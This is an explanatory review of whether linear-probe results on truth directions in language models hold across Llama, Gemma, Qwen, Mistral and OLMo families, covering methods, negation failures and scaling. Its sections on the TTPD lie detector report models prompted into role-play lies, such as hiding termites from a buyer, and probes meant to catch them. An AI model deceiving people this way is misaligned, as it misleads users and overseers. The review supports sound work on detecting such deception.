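# Do linear probe findings on truth, confidence and internal state hold across language model families?

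## Linear probes and what it means for a result to hold in another model family

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. In a language model, the property might be whether a statement is true, whether the model's answer will be correct, or whether the model is producing a deceptive reply. Researchers first used probes mainly to look for grammar, such as parts of speech. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's wide use and its known weaknesses. A reliable probe for truth or deception would be useful because it could check a model without trusting its output.

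Training a probe requires access to a model's activations, so most of this work uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share an architecture, a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units) and much of their training. Examples are Llama from Meta, Gemma from Google, Qwen from Alibaba and Mistral from the French company Mistral AI. Many findings come from a single family. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied truth only in LLaMA-2 models and warned that some of their results might not apply to other language models. Experiments can test whether such a result holds elsewhere, but "holds" can mean several things, and distinguishing them requires some detail about how probes work.

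### The residual stream, layers and token positions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers or more, and updates that vector in a series of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. A standard layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector. After layer L the residual stream at a token is therefore a sum:

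h(L) = h(0) + [A(1) + M(1)] + … + [A(L) + M(L)]

Here h(0) is the token's initial vector, and A(k) and M(k) are what the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer k added.

Most probes take h at one layer and one token position, and both choices affect the result. Marks and Tegmark used the punctuation mark at the end of each statement, after finding that activations around that point influenced whether the model went on to answer TRUE or FALSE. When they used the last word instead, the largest differences sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. Models have different numbers of layers, so comparisons between families usually match layers by relative depth. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used layer 14 of 32 in a Llama model and a Qwen model and layer 21 of 48 in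 a Gemma model, about 44% of the way through each.

### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe is a direction w in the space of activations. Its score for a text with activations h is the dot product w·h, the sum of each number in h multiplied by the matching number in w. To find w, a researcher collects texts with known labels (y = 1 for true, y = 0 for false), runs them through the model and records h for each.

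There are two common ways to fit a probe. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), and searches for the w and b that minimize the total of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the training texts, usually with a penalty on large weights. The mean difference method calculates w directly as the average activation of the true texts minus that of the false ones, w = μ₁ − μ₀.

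Logistic regression and the mean difference can give different directions from the same data. Suppose truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature, such as sentence length, varies along another that is not orthogonal to it. Marks and Tegmark point out that logistic regression then tilts w to cancel the interference from that feature, which helps classification but moves w away from the direction of truth. The mean difference does not account for how activations vary within each class. Linear discriminant analysis corrects it for that variation: w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the covariance of the activations within the classes.

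A probe needs to be tested on texts it was not trained on. Researchers usually hold out a random share of the dataset, often a fifth, and score the probe on it. A harder test uses a different dataset.

Many studies report the result as an AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If two true statements score 4 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5 the ranking is reversed, so the probe carries information but with the wrong sign. Because AUROC doesn't use a cut-off, a probe can rank new texts well and still misclassify most of them at the cut-off that worked for the old ones.

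The method used to fit a probe can matter as much as the model. On truthfulness and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker's spread-corrected probes reached held-out AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 in all three families, while the plain mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. A replication attempt that changes both the method and the model would confound their effects.

### Why a high held-out score is weak evidence

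Held-out texts share the template and topic of the training texts, so any feature that tracks the label in the training texts also tracks it in the held-out texts. For example, in true statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", the two names also commonly occur together, so a direction for close association would score about as well as a direction for truth. The problem is worse when the dataset has fewer texts than the activations have dimensions, which is often the case because activations have thousands. A linear classifier can then typically fit any labelling of its training texts, and many different directions fit equally well. A held-out test detects pure memorization but doesn't show which of the features that track the label the probe has found, and the probe's score can be much lower on data from other sources. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for harmful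 requests in two Gemma-3 models scored 98.8% to 100% on data like their training data and 7.5% to 34.2% on two other collections of harmful requests.

Control tasks address part of the problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the texts and gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same at every occurrence. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized which word goes with which label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Random labels do nothing about association in the city example,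 however, because they break the link with association as well as the link with truth. A control has to be built around the particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position in a chain of reasoning: it shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position, and the real probes still beat the controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Some researchers also doubt the logic of random labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that looked highly selective by other tests reached 74.48% on a control task, which led the authors to question whether success on random labels really comes from the probe alone. (Another common control trains the same probe on a randomly initialized model.)

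### Steering

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the activations contain some information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, stresses that later layers may never use that information. Steering tests whether they do by adding the direction w to the activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as expected. It replaces h with h + a‖h‖w, where w has length 1, ‖h‖ is the length of h and a sets the strength. If w stands for truth, adding it should make the model more likely to label a false statement TRUE.

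Pushing a model's activations far enough in any direction will change its output, so a steering effect needs to be compared with a baseline, such as a random direction of the same size. Sadeghi and Becker also measured how much each push shifted the model's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences, and compared directions at an equal shift. In all three of their models, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the one that best steered it, so steering has to be tested separately from detection.

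### Why two models' directions cannot be compared number by number

We learn little from comparing a Llama model's truth direction with a Gemma model's number by number. The two lists of numbers may differ in length, in which case their dot product is undefined. Equal length would not help much, because, as Elhage and colleagues note, one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every weight matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour.

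For example, in two dimensions, let the text's activation be h = (3, 4) and the probe be w = (1, 0), so the score is 3. Rotating both by a quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), gives h = (−4, 3) and w = (0, 1), and the score is still 3. But applying the old w to the new h gives −4. There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to have the same rotation.

Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that individual coordinates do have some special significance in practice, and provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each dimension separately. That gives no reason to expect the 500th coordinate of one model to match the 500th of another. The scale of activations also differs between models. The average variance per dimension within a class was about 0.01 in Sadeghi and Becker's Llama model and between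 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model.

Researchers can get around this in two ways. They can train a new probe in each model with the same procedure and data, which gives a refitted probe. Or they can train a probe in one model and move it into another using a map between their activation spaces, which gives a carried probe. They can fit this map on ordinary text unrelated to the property. Both methods compare things that a rotation does not change, such as scores on the same texts, angles between directions inside one model, and effects on output.

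### Five claims that "it replicates" can make

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what justifies extending a finding about one model's internals to another, and argues that the field has no settled answer. He suggests that components of two models might match in function, position, when they emerge during training, how they relate to other components, or geometry. Components that match in one of these ways may not match in the others. In small models that differed only in random seed and size, he found that attention heads focused on the preceding token emerged at similar points in training but varied more in position. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish weak universality, where models share algorithms but encode them differently, from strong universality, where the representations also converge. They find less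 support for strong universality.

For a linear probe, "it replicates" can make any of these claims:

1. Same score: a refitted probe does well on held-out data of the same kind.
2. Same geometry: directions stand in the same relation to one another inside each model, for instance at similar angles.
3. Same generalization: the refitted probes succeed on the same new datasets and fail on the same new datasets.
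4. Transfer: a carried probe works in the second model.
5. Same steering effect: adding the direction changes the output of both models in the same way and to a similar degree.

The list orders the claims roughly from least to most demanding, but two models can satisfy a later claim without satisfying an earlier one.

An example with two imaginary models from different developers, Alder and Birch, shows how they differ. A researcher collects 1,000 statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", half of them true. She trains a truth probe in Alder on 800 of them and tests it on the other 200, then repeats the procedure in Birch.

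| Claim | Measurement (all numbers invented) | Alder | Birch | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score | AUROC, held-out city statements | 0.97 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Same geometry | Cosine between the truth directions for cities and for word translations | 0.71 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Same generalization | AUROC, comparisons of numbers | 0.58 | 0.56 | No, because of the next row |
| | AUROC, negated city statements | 0.91 | 0.34 | |
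| Transfer | AUROC in Birch of Alder's carried probe, held-out city statements | – | 0.90 | Yes |
| Same steering effect | False statements labelled TRUE, before and after steering | 8% → 71% | 9% → 15% | No |

The two models' results look similar on the held-out statements. In both models, the truth direction for cities is also fairly close to the one for statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'", as measured by cosine, where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 that they are at right angles.

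The two probes behave differently on some new data. Both are near chance on comparisons of numbers, and this shared failure counts in favour of the claim. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France", Alder's probe still works, while Birch's ranks a false statement above a true one about two times in three. Birch's probe probably picked up word association. "Paris" and "France" go together with or without the "not", so the probe gives a high score to a sentence that negation has made false. The cosine could not reveal this because truth and association coincide in both datasets used to compute it.

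The carried probe can reveal information in Birch's activations that refitting could not. Its AUROC in Birch is 0.90, compared with 0.96 for Birch's own probe, so it keeps 87% of that probe's margin above chance (0.40 of 0.46). Suppose it also scores 0.80 on the negated statements, where Birch's own probe scored 0.34. Then Birch's activations do distinguish true from false under negation, and Birch's own probe failed because its training data did not separate truth from association.

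To test steering, the researcher shifts each model's activations along its own refitted direction, at a strength that disturbs unrelated text equally. In Alder, this raises the share of false statements labelled TRUE from 8% to 71%, while a random direction raises it to 10%. In Birch, the share rises from 9% to 15%, compared with 14% for a random direction. The direction that classified Birch's held-out statements almost perfectly therefore affects its answers hardly more than a random one does. This result applies only to this direction at this layer, and Birch may well compute its answers from truth information along some other direction.

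## A two-dimensional truth subspace found in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models

Early truth probes worked on plain statements but failed on statements containing the word "not". In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained this failure with two directions in activation space, and found both directions in models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

### The dispute over negation

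In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe, to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained it on statements about five topics, tested it on a sixth, and repeated this with activations from five different layers. Its high accuracy suggested that the two models represent truth internally.

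All of the training statements were affirmative. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated such statements by inserting "not", the classifier failed. They concluded that it had learned a feature that accompanies truth in the training data but not outside it. Testing on a held-out topic could not have exposed this, because the held-out statements were affirmative too.

Marks and Tegmark measured one candidate for such a feature, the probability that a model assigns to a text. In LLaMA-2-70B, probability and truth correlated at 0.85 across statements like "The city of Paris is in France", but at −0.63 across their negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigned "France" the highest probability of any country, although that completion makes the sentence false. A probe that tracked probability would therefore give reversed results on negated statements, as Birch's did.

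They also found that probes trained on city statements and their negations did better on other datasets than probes trained on city statements alone, mostly because they could handle negated statements about Spanish words. The result is consistent with a model having one truth direction, which affirmative statements alone fail to isolate. It is also consistent with a model having separate truth directions for affirmative and negated statements, with the mixed data yielding a compromise between them.

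### Two truth directions in one equation

To decide between these accounts, Bürger and colleagues collected six sets of affirmative statements: 1,496 on the locations of cities, 354 on Spanish words, 186 on chemical symbols, 164 on classes of animals, 406 on where inventors lived, and 561 on assorted scientific facts. They negated every statement with "not". For further tests, they joined statements with "and" or "or" and translated some of them into German.

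Their main model was the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B. They gave it one statement at a time, with no question attached, and recorded the residual stream in layer 12 at the last token. They picked that layer because the activations for true and false statements differed most there, relative to the variation within each class.

They modelled the activation a of each statement as:

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

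Here μ is the average activation of the statement's dataset, with affirmative and negated versions of a topic counted as separate datasets. The truth label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G and the polarity-sensitive truth direction t_P are the same for all topics. Among affirmative statements, t_P points towards the true ones, but among negated statements it points towards the false ones.

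| Statement | τ | p | Predicted activation, minus μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P |

In the table, the sign of t_P is positive in both rows about France and negative in both rows about Japan, so t_P tracks whether the claim would be true without the "not". The word association that probably misled Birch's probe behaves the same way. Under the equation, a model can therefore have both a general truth direction and a direction that could mislead a probe trained on affirmative data.

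Bürger and colleagues found t_G and t_P by minimizing the total squared distance between the predicted and actual activations, using equal numbers of statements from each topic. This is ordinary least squares, which has an exact solution. With balanced data, t_G = (D_A + D_N)/4 and t_P = (D_A − D_N)/4, where D_A is the difference in mean activation between true and false affirmative statements and D_N is the same difference for negated statements.

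Least squares would return two such vectors for any model, even an untrained one, so the evidence has to come from testing whether the vectors separate true statements from false ones. Along t_G, true and false statements of both polarities separated with an AUROC of 0.98. When the researchers left one topic out of the fit and tested on it, AUROCs along t_G were close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, they were close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones, which means that negation almost completely reversed the order of true and false statements.

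True and false comparisons of numbers, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separated along t_G but not along t_P. Bürger and colleagues infer that the model does not treat every statement as either affirmative or negated. The result could also be explained if t_P reflects word association, because the numbers in these sentences are not associated with each other the way "Paris" and "France" are.

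To check whether two directions are enough, they also averaged the activations of the true statements and of the false statements in each dataset, which removes most variation unrelated to truth. They then looked for the directions along which these averages vary most. The top two accounted for more than 60% of the variance and nearly coincided with t_G and t_P (cosines of 0.98 and 0.97). Adding "and" statements, "or" statements and German translations produced no third direction of similar importance. But the same two directions account for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations.

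After the researchers removed both directions from the training activations, a new probe could still separate true from false city statements, so city statements must have features of their own that correlate with truth. Most probes trained this way failed on other topics. One that was also trained on "and" statements generalized to "and" and "or" statements about other topics, which suggests at least a little shared structure beyond the two directions.

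### When an affirmative-only probe works, fails or reverses

Bürger and colleagues say the negation failure occurs because a direction learned from affirmative statements mixes t_G and t_P. Their equation also implies when a probe using this direction will fail and how badly. The calculation below is an inference from the equation, not a result in their paper.

Take a mean difference probe trained only on affirmative statements. From the first two rows of the table above, its direction is:

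w = (t_G + t_P) − (−t_G − t_P) = 2(t_G + t_P)

From the last two rows, the mean difference between true and false negated statements is 2(t_G − t_P). The gap between their average scores on the probe is the dot product of the two:

gap on negated statements = 2(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The cross terms cancel, so this holds whatever the angle between t_G and t_P. If t_G is longer, the probe still scores true negated statements higher than false ones on average. If the lengths are equal, it cannot separate true from false, and if t_P is longer, it scores the false ones higher.

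Suppose t_G has length 3 and t_P has length 2. The gap on negated statements is 4(9 − 4) = 20. If the two directions are at right angles, the gap on affirmative statements is 4(9 + 4) = 52, so the negated gap is a bit more than a third of the affirmative one. With the lengths swapped, the gap on affirmative statements is still 52, but the gap on negated ones is −20. AUROCs also depend on the spread of the scores, so the last two columns below assume that, with w scaled to length 1, the scores in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.

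| Length of t_G | Length of t_P | Gap, affirmative | Gap, negated | AUROC, affirmative | AUROC, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 52 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 50 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 52 | −20 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

The scores on affirmative statements are nearly the same in all three rows. Two models could therefore give identical held-out results and contain the same two directions, yet the probe could still work on negated statements in one model and reverse its labels in the other. Predicting which will happen in a new family requires finding t_G and t_P and measuring their relative lengths.

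The equation also explains why mixed training data helps. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the t_P terms cancel in the average and the mean difference is 2t_G. Logistic regression does not reduce to averages like this, so the calculation is only a guide for logistic probes.

Marks and Tegmark's observations of LLaMA-2-13B fit the same pattern. In early layers, the direction from false to true for city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in somewhat later layers and lined up later still. In terms of the equation, t_P is longer than t_G at first, then they are equal in length, and then t_G is longer.

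### The TTPD classifier and its 94% accuracy

Projecting activations onto a direction ranks statements, but a lie detector also needs a cut-off. Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It first learns t_G by the fit described above, then learns a polarity direction, distinct from t_P, that separates affirmative from negated statements regardless of truth. It then projects each activation onto t_G and the polarity direction, and trains a logistic regression on these two numbers. It uses the polarity direction because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cut-offs along t_G.

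On topics left out of training, TTPD classified 93.9% of statements correctly, compared with 94.6% for logistic regression and 92.2% for a mean difference probe with a fitted cut-off. The training data for all three probes included negated statements. For new topics in a format used in training, including these statements seems to matter more than using TTPD's two-direction method.

The other 94% comes from a test on lies that the model wrote itself. The researchers gave LLaMA3-8B-Instruct 26 role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites, each with and without an incentive to lie. They collected four replies to each version, and one researcher sorted the 208 replies by hand. On the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, TTPD was 93.8% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the mean difference and 79% for logistic regression. Here t_G does have an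 advantage, but the much simpler mean difference achieves most of the same improvement over logistic regression.

This second figure deserves some caution because it leaves out 41 replies judged ambiguous and 63 that fitted no category. TTPD scored only 59% on the ambiguous lies. A probe might also detect the incentive in the prompt instead of the lie. TTPD did classify honest replies as honest 82% of the time when the prompt contained an incentive, but the model gave only six such replies.

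Many of the errors came from the placement of the cut-off between true and false. When cities were the held-out topic, TTPD misclassified about 200 city statements, nearly all of them false statements labelled true, even though every false city statement scored lower along t_G than every true one. If a replication reports only accuracy, readers could mistake this kind of error for a missing truth direction.

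### The same analysis in five more models

Bürger and colleagues call their two-dimensional truth subspace universal because they repeated the analysis in five more models. They chose the layer separately for each model, using the same rule, and fitted new directions.

| Model | Layer used | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B base | 12 | Two-dimensional subspace; results similar to the main model |
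| LLaMA2-13B chat | 14 | Same |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 13 | Same |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 16 | Same, but using t_P as well as t_G would allow much higher accuracy |
| Gemma-2-27B-Instruct | about 20 | Same |

The two directions also appear in the base version of LLaMA3-8B, which has not gone through the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant, so they cannot come from that training.

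The remark about Gemma-7B points to a real difference between models. In all six, true and false statements separate in the plane spanned by t_G and t_P, but in Gemma-7B, t_G alone evidently misses a good deal of that separation. The invented lengths from before show how this can happen. If t_G has length 2 and t_P length 3, the averages of true and false statements are 4 apart along t_G. A classifier that knew the polarity of each statement could use t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones, and the averages would then be about 7.2 apart. No single linear probe can do this for both polarities, because the contribution of t_P changes sign between them.

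"It replicates" can mean five things, and this study supports the first two, same score and same geometry, with refitted probes. It also offers some evidence for the third, same generalization, because the researchers repeated the tests on "and" statements, "or" statements and German in every model. The support for same geometry is fairly loose. Both directions exist in each model and behave alike, but they count as universal in this sense even if the ratio of their lengths differs between models, and that ratio determines what happens to an affirmative-only probe.

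The study did not test the other two claims. Bürger and colleagues did not apply a probe trained on one model to another, although they take their result as support for the hypothesis that different models' representations converge. They also did not steer any model along t_G or t_P, which they list as future work.

They also note that TTPD uses only one of the two truth dimensions and that they tested it on a small range of statement types and scenarios. They showed that truth takes up at least two dimensions, so their claim of universality covers those two, and any further structure might differ between models. They did not know whether the findings apply to larger or multimodal models.

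Later work supports the caution about dimensions. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports several further directions, nearly at right angles to the mean difference, that also steer a model's true-or-false answers. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) trained probes with more than two classes and found that the direction for "true" was not the exact opposite of the direction for "false". Bürger and colleagues' equation could not have revealed this, because it labels statements only +1 or −1 and so treats true and false as exact opposites.

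### Later tests in Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen

Several groups have since reused the datasets or the classifier. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) applies TTPD and the held-out-topic test to LLaMA3.1-8B, LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B, and one set of its TTPD probes averaged 0.93. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) refits probes in Mistral-7B-v0.3, training each on five datasets and testing it on a sixth. Accuracy on city statements was 93.8% in the base model and 95.9% in the instruction-tuned model, and accuracy on Spanish translations was about 84% in both. These results support the claim that truth probes generalize across topics in Mistral, but they don't isolate t_P.

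*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) provides a more direct check, using a different method on city statements in Llama 2. It finds three orthogonal directions that together encode truth and polarity, which is consistent with the two-dimensional truth subspace found by Bürger and colleagues. One direction separates statements by whether the claim without "not" is true, just as t_P does. Another separates affirmative from negated statements. Bürger and colleagues also have this direction, as the polarity direction in TTPD. It is missing from their truth subspace only because they subtract a separate average for each polarity before fitting.

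Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, extended the test to Qwen, a family the original study left out. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction fitted to affirmative statements scored an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated facts, so the activations did separate true from false under negation.

Vicidomini also measured a cosine of −0.415 between the affirmative and negated truth directions. By the calculation above, a negative cosine means that t_P is longer than t_G, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements should reverse, as it did. If the affirmative and negated mean differences are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G in this model. This is good evidence that the two-direction account applies to Qwen, though it comes from one small model at one layer.

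*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) raises a more serious objection to the word "universal". They trained a probe on affirmative city statements at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 but high in the middle layers.

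Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains at each layer. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and by layer 16 t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling. Layer 12 is the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed in the closely related LLaMA3-8B. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional subspace as a stage the model passes through while it computes whether a statement is true, rather than a general property of truth directions.

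Their measurements agree well with the equation. If t_G and t_P are roughly at right angles, the variance each explains is proportional to its squared length, so the probe should reverse at layer 7 and recover once t_G is longer than t_P. The objection is that a result at a single layer doesn't describe the whole model. This also affects comparisons between families, because Bürger and colleagues chose each model's layer by how well true and false statements separate, and that rule may pick a different stage of processing in a Gemma model than in a Llama model.

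Copying a layer number from one family to another would be worse. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained TTPD at successive layers of Gemma-2-9B, and accuracy stayed between 48% and 54% through the first ten of the model's 42 layers. A researcher who tried only those ten would have reported that the truth direction does not replicate in Gemma. The prompts differed from the bare statements used in the Llama tests, so this is not a clean comparison of the two families.

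Depth does not explain everything either. Vicidomini's reversal occurred halfway through the Qwen model, at layer 14 of 28, but by the halfway point of Llama-3.1-8B, t_G had already overtaken t_P. The two models come from different families, but the Llama model is also about five times as large, so the difference could be due to family or size. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, favour an explanation based on capability. They found that the affirmative and general truth directions become more alike as models become more capable, and left TTPD out of their main experiments partly for that reason.

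## Truth directions and model size within the Llama family

Probes reverse under negation halfway through Vicidomini's Qwen model but not halfway through Llama-3.1-8B. Either model family or size could explain the difference. Comparing several sizes from one family rules out family as an explanation, and early comparisons of this kind used Llama models.

### Three sizes of LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They gave each model comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variance. In the 7B model, statements grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". A feature for "the first number is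 bigger" would produce this pattern, because when the first number is bigger, "larger than" statements are true and "smaller than" statements are false. In the 70B model, true statements of both kinds separated from false ones along a common direction.

Probes also generalized better in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both kinds of comparison correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish words. This held for all three training methods tested.

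Steering results were more mixed, because whether the larger model looked easier to steer depended on how the probe was fitted. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on city statements and added their directions to the activations for false statements about Spanish words. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. From the 13B model to the 70B model, the effect rose from 0.13 to 0.55 with logistic regression but fell from 0.77 to 0.58 with the mean difference.

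They suggest that larger models represent more abstract concepts, perhaps including truth. The evidence comes from three models in one family, with activations read at the same kind of token in each. Reading only that kind of token may have missed some of what the 70B model contains, because the punctuation mark after a statement held information that influenced the model's answer for city statements but not for Spanish ones.

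### Negation in eight Llama models

Levinstein and Herrmann had attributed probes' failure on negated statements to the probing method. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues suspected that the cause was in the models instead. They trained probes on affirmative statements about one topic and tested them on the negations of those statements, so the test required no new facts. They used statements on six topics collected by Bürger and colleagues, with small corrections to the wording.

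They tried four kinds of probe. Three are linear: logistic regression, the mean difference, and a support vector machine, which picks the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. The fourth is a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's. They chose each model's layer by the same rule Bürger and colleagues used, and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC on negated statements was above 0.5.

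| Model | Layer (base, chat) | Successful topics, base | Successful topics, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12, 13 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13, 13 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12, 13 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33, 33 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the four probes performed almost equally well, so more complex probes had little or no advantage. An appendix adds one model from another family, Mistral-7B-v0.1. Its probes succeeded on four topics but barely generalized on scientific facts, similar to the results for Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-3.1-8B.

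Bao and colleagues also checked whether probes would find a truth direction in an untrained model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, trained probes on 70% of the statements about animals and tested them on the rest. The AUROCs were 0.50 for logistic regression and the support vector machine, 0.52 for the neural network and 0.58 for the mean difference. With the trained weights, all four probes scored 1.0. The 0.58 is not evidence of a real signal, because the test set had only about 49 statements and chance would typically move an AUROC by about 0.08.

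This control shows that the probes depend on something the model learned in training, but not that they detect truth. A model with random weights also hasn't learned which words go together, so a probe that detected only word association would pass the same control.

Probes trained on affirmative and negated statements together did well on quite different material. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct, which implies that only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct. Mistral-7B behaved much like the Llama model on most question-answering tests. However, listing the possible answers, "yes" and "no", made the probes less accurate on a reading comprehension test for Mistral but generally helped for Llama.

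### Whether the weaker models lack a consistent truth direction

Bao and colleagues conclude that "not all LLMs exhibit consistent truth directions" and that more capable models have more consistent ones. The first claim is stronger than the negation test supports.

A probe with no information would exceed the 0.5 threshold about half the time, so success on four topics out of six is weak evidence. Failure on all six is more informative, because an uninformative probe would do this only once in 64 tries if the topics were independent. The probes in Llama-2-7B therefore probably gave reversed results on at least some topics, which means they had found something systematic.

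A model can have a consistent truth direction even if a probe's predictions reverse on negated statements. A mean difference probe trained on affirmative statements reverses in this way whenever the polarity-sensitive direction t_P is longer than the general direction t_G. Vicidomini's Qwen model, where the general direction worked under negation, would fail Bao's test for this reason. Similarly, Bao's probes failed on two topics in LLaMA-2-13B chat, although Bürger and colleagues had found both directions in that model. To show that a model has no consistent truth direction, researchers would need to train probes on both affirmative and negated statements and find that these also fail on new topics.

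Both accounts can be right if t_G grows relative to t_P as models become more capable. Suppose the ratio of t_G's length to t_P's in a weak model is 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95 on six topics (these numbers are invented). The affirmative-only probe fails on all six because every ratio is below 1. If every ratio rises by 30%, four pass 1 and the probe succeeds on those topics. It succeeds on five if the ratios rise by 60%, and on all six if they rise by 110%. A gradual change in the ratios could therefore produce the counts in the table. Bao and colleagues did not measure the two lengths or the angle between the directions, so their results can't confirm this.

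Some of their other evidence does suggest a real weakness in the smaller models. In Llama-2-7B, the separation between true and false statements showed a clear peak across layers only for statements about Spanish words, and there was very little separation for the other five topics. A strong general truth direction should have produced more separation on those topics. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements also did better on "and" and "or" statements in the more capable Llama models. Reversal under negation can't easily explain that trend, because the training data already included negated statements. However, more capable models may simply be better at working out what "or" implies.

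### Size, generation and training

The models in the table differ in generation as well as size. The count is zero for Llama-2-7B and four for Llama-2-13B, a larger model from the same generation. It is also four for Llama-3.1-8B, which is newer than Llama-2-7B but nearly the same size. Newer training seems to help about as much as extra parameters, which fits Bao's emphasis on capability better than an explanation based on size alone.

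A much larger study helps separate the two. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained truth probes at several points during the training of OLMo-3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. In the 7B model, probe error (1 minus AUROC) fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.151 at the end of the first training stage, and was 0.111 in the released base model. The released 32B model had an error of 0.072. Error therefore fell more over the 7B model's training than it did between the released 7B and 32B models, though the first checkpoint comes from very early in training.

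Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to be a chat assistant, often reduced error too. In Qwen2.5, the instruction-tuned models had 13% to 40% less error than the base models, depending on size. But two instruction-tuned 27B models, from Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, had slightly more error than expected from the trend for Qwen3.5 base models.

### Size series in Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo models

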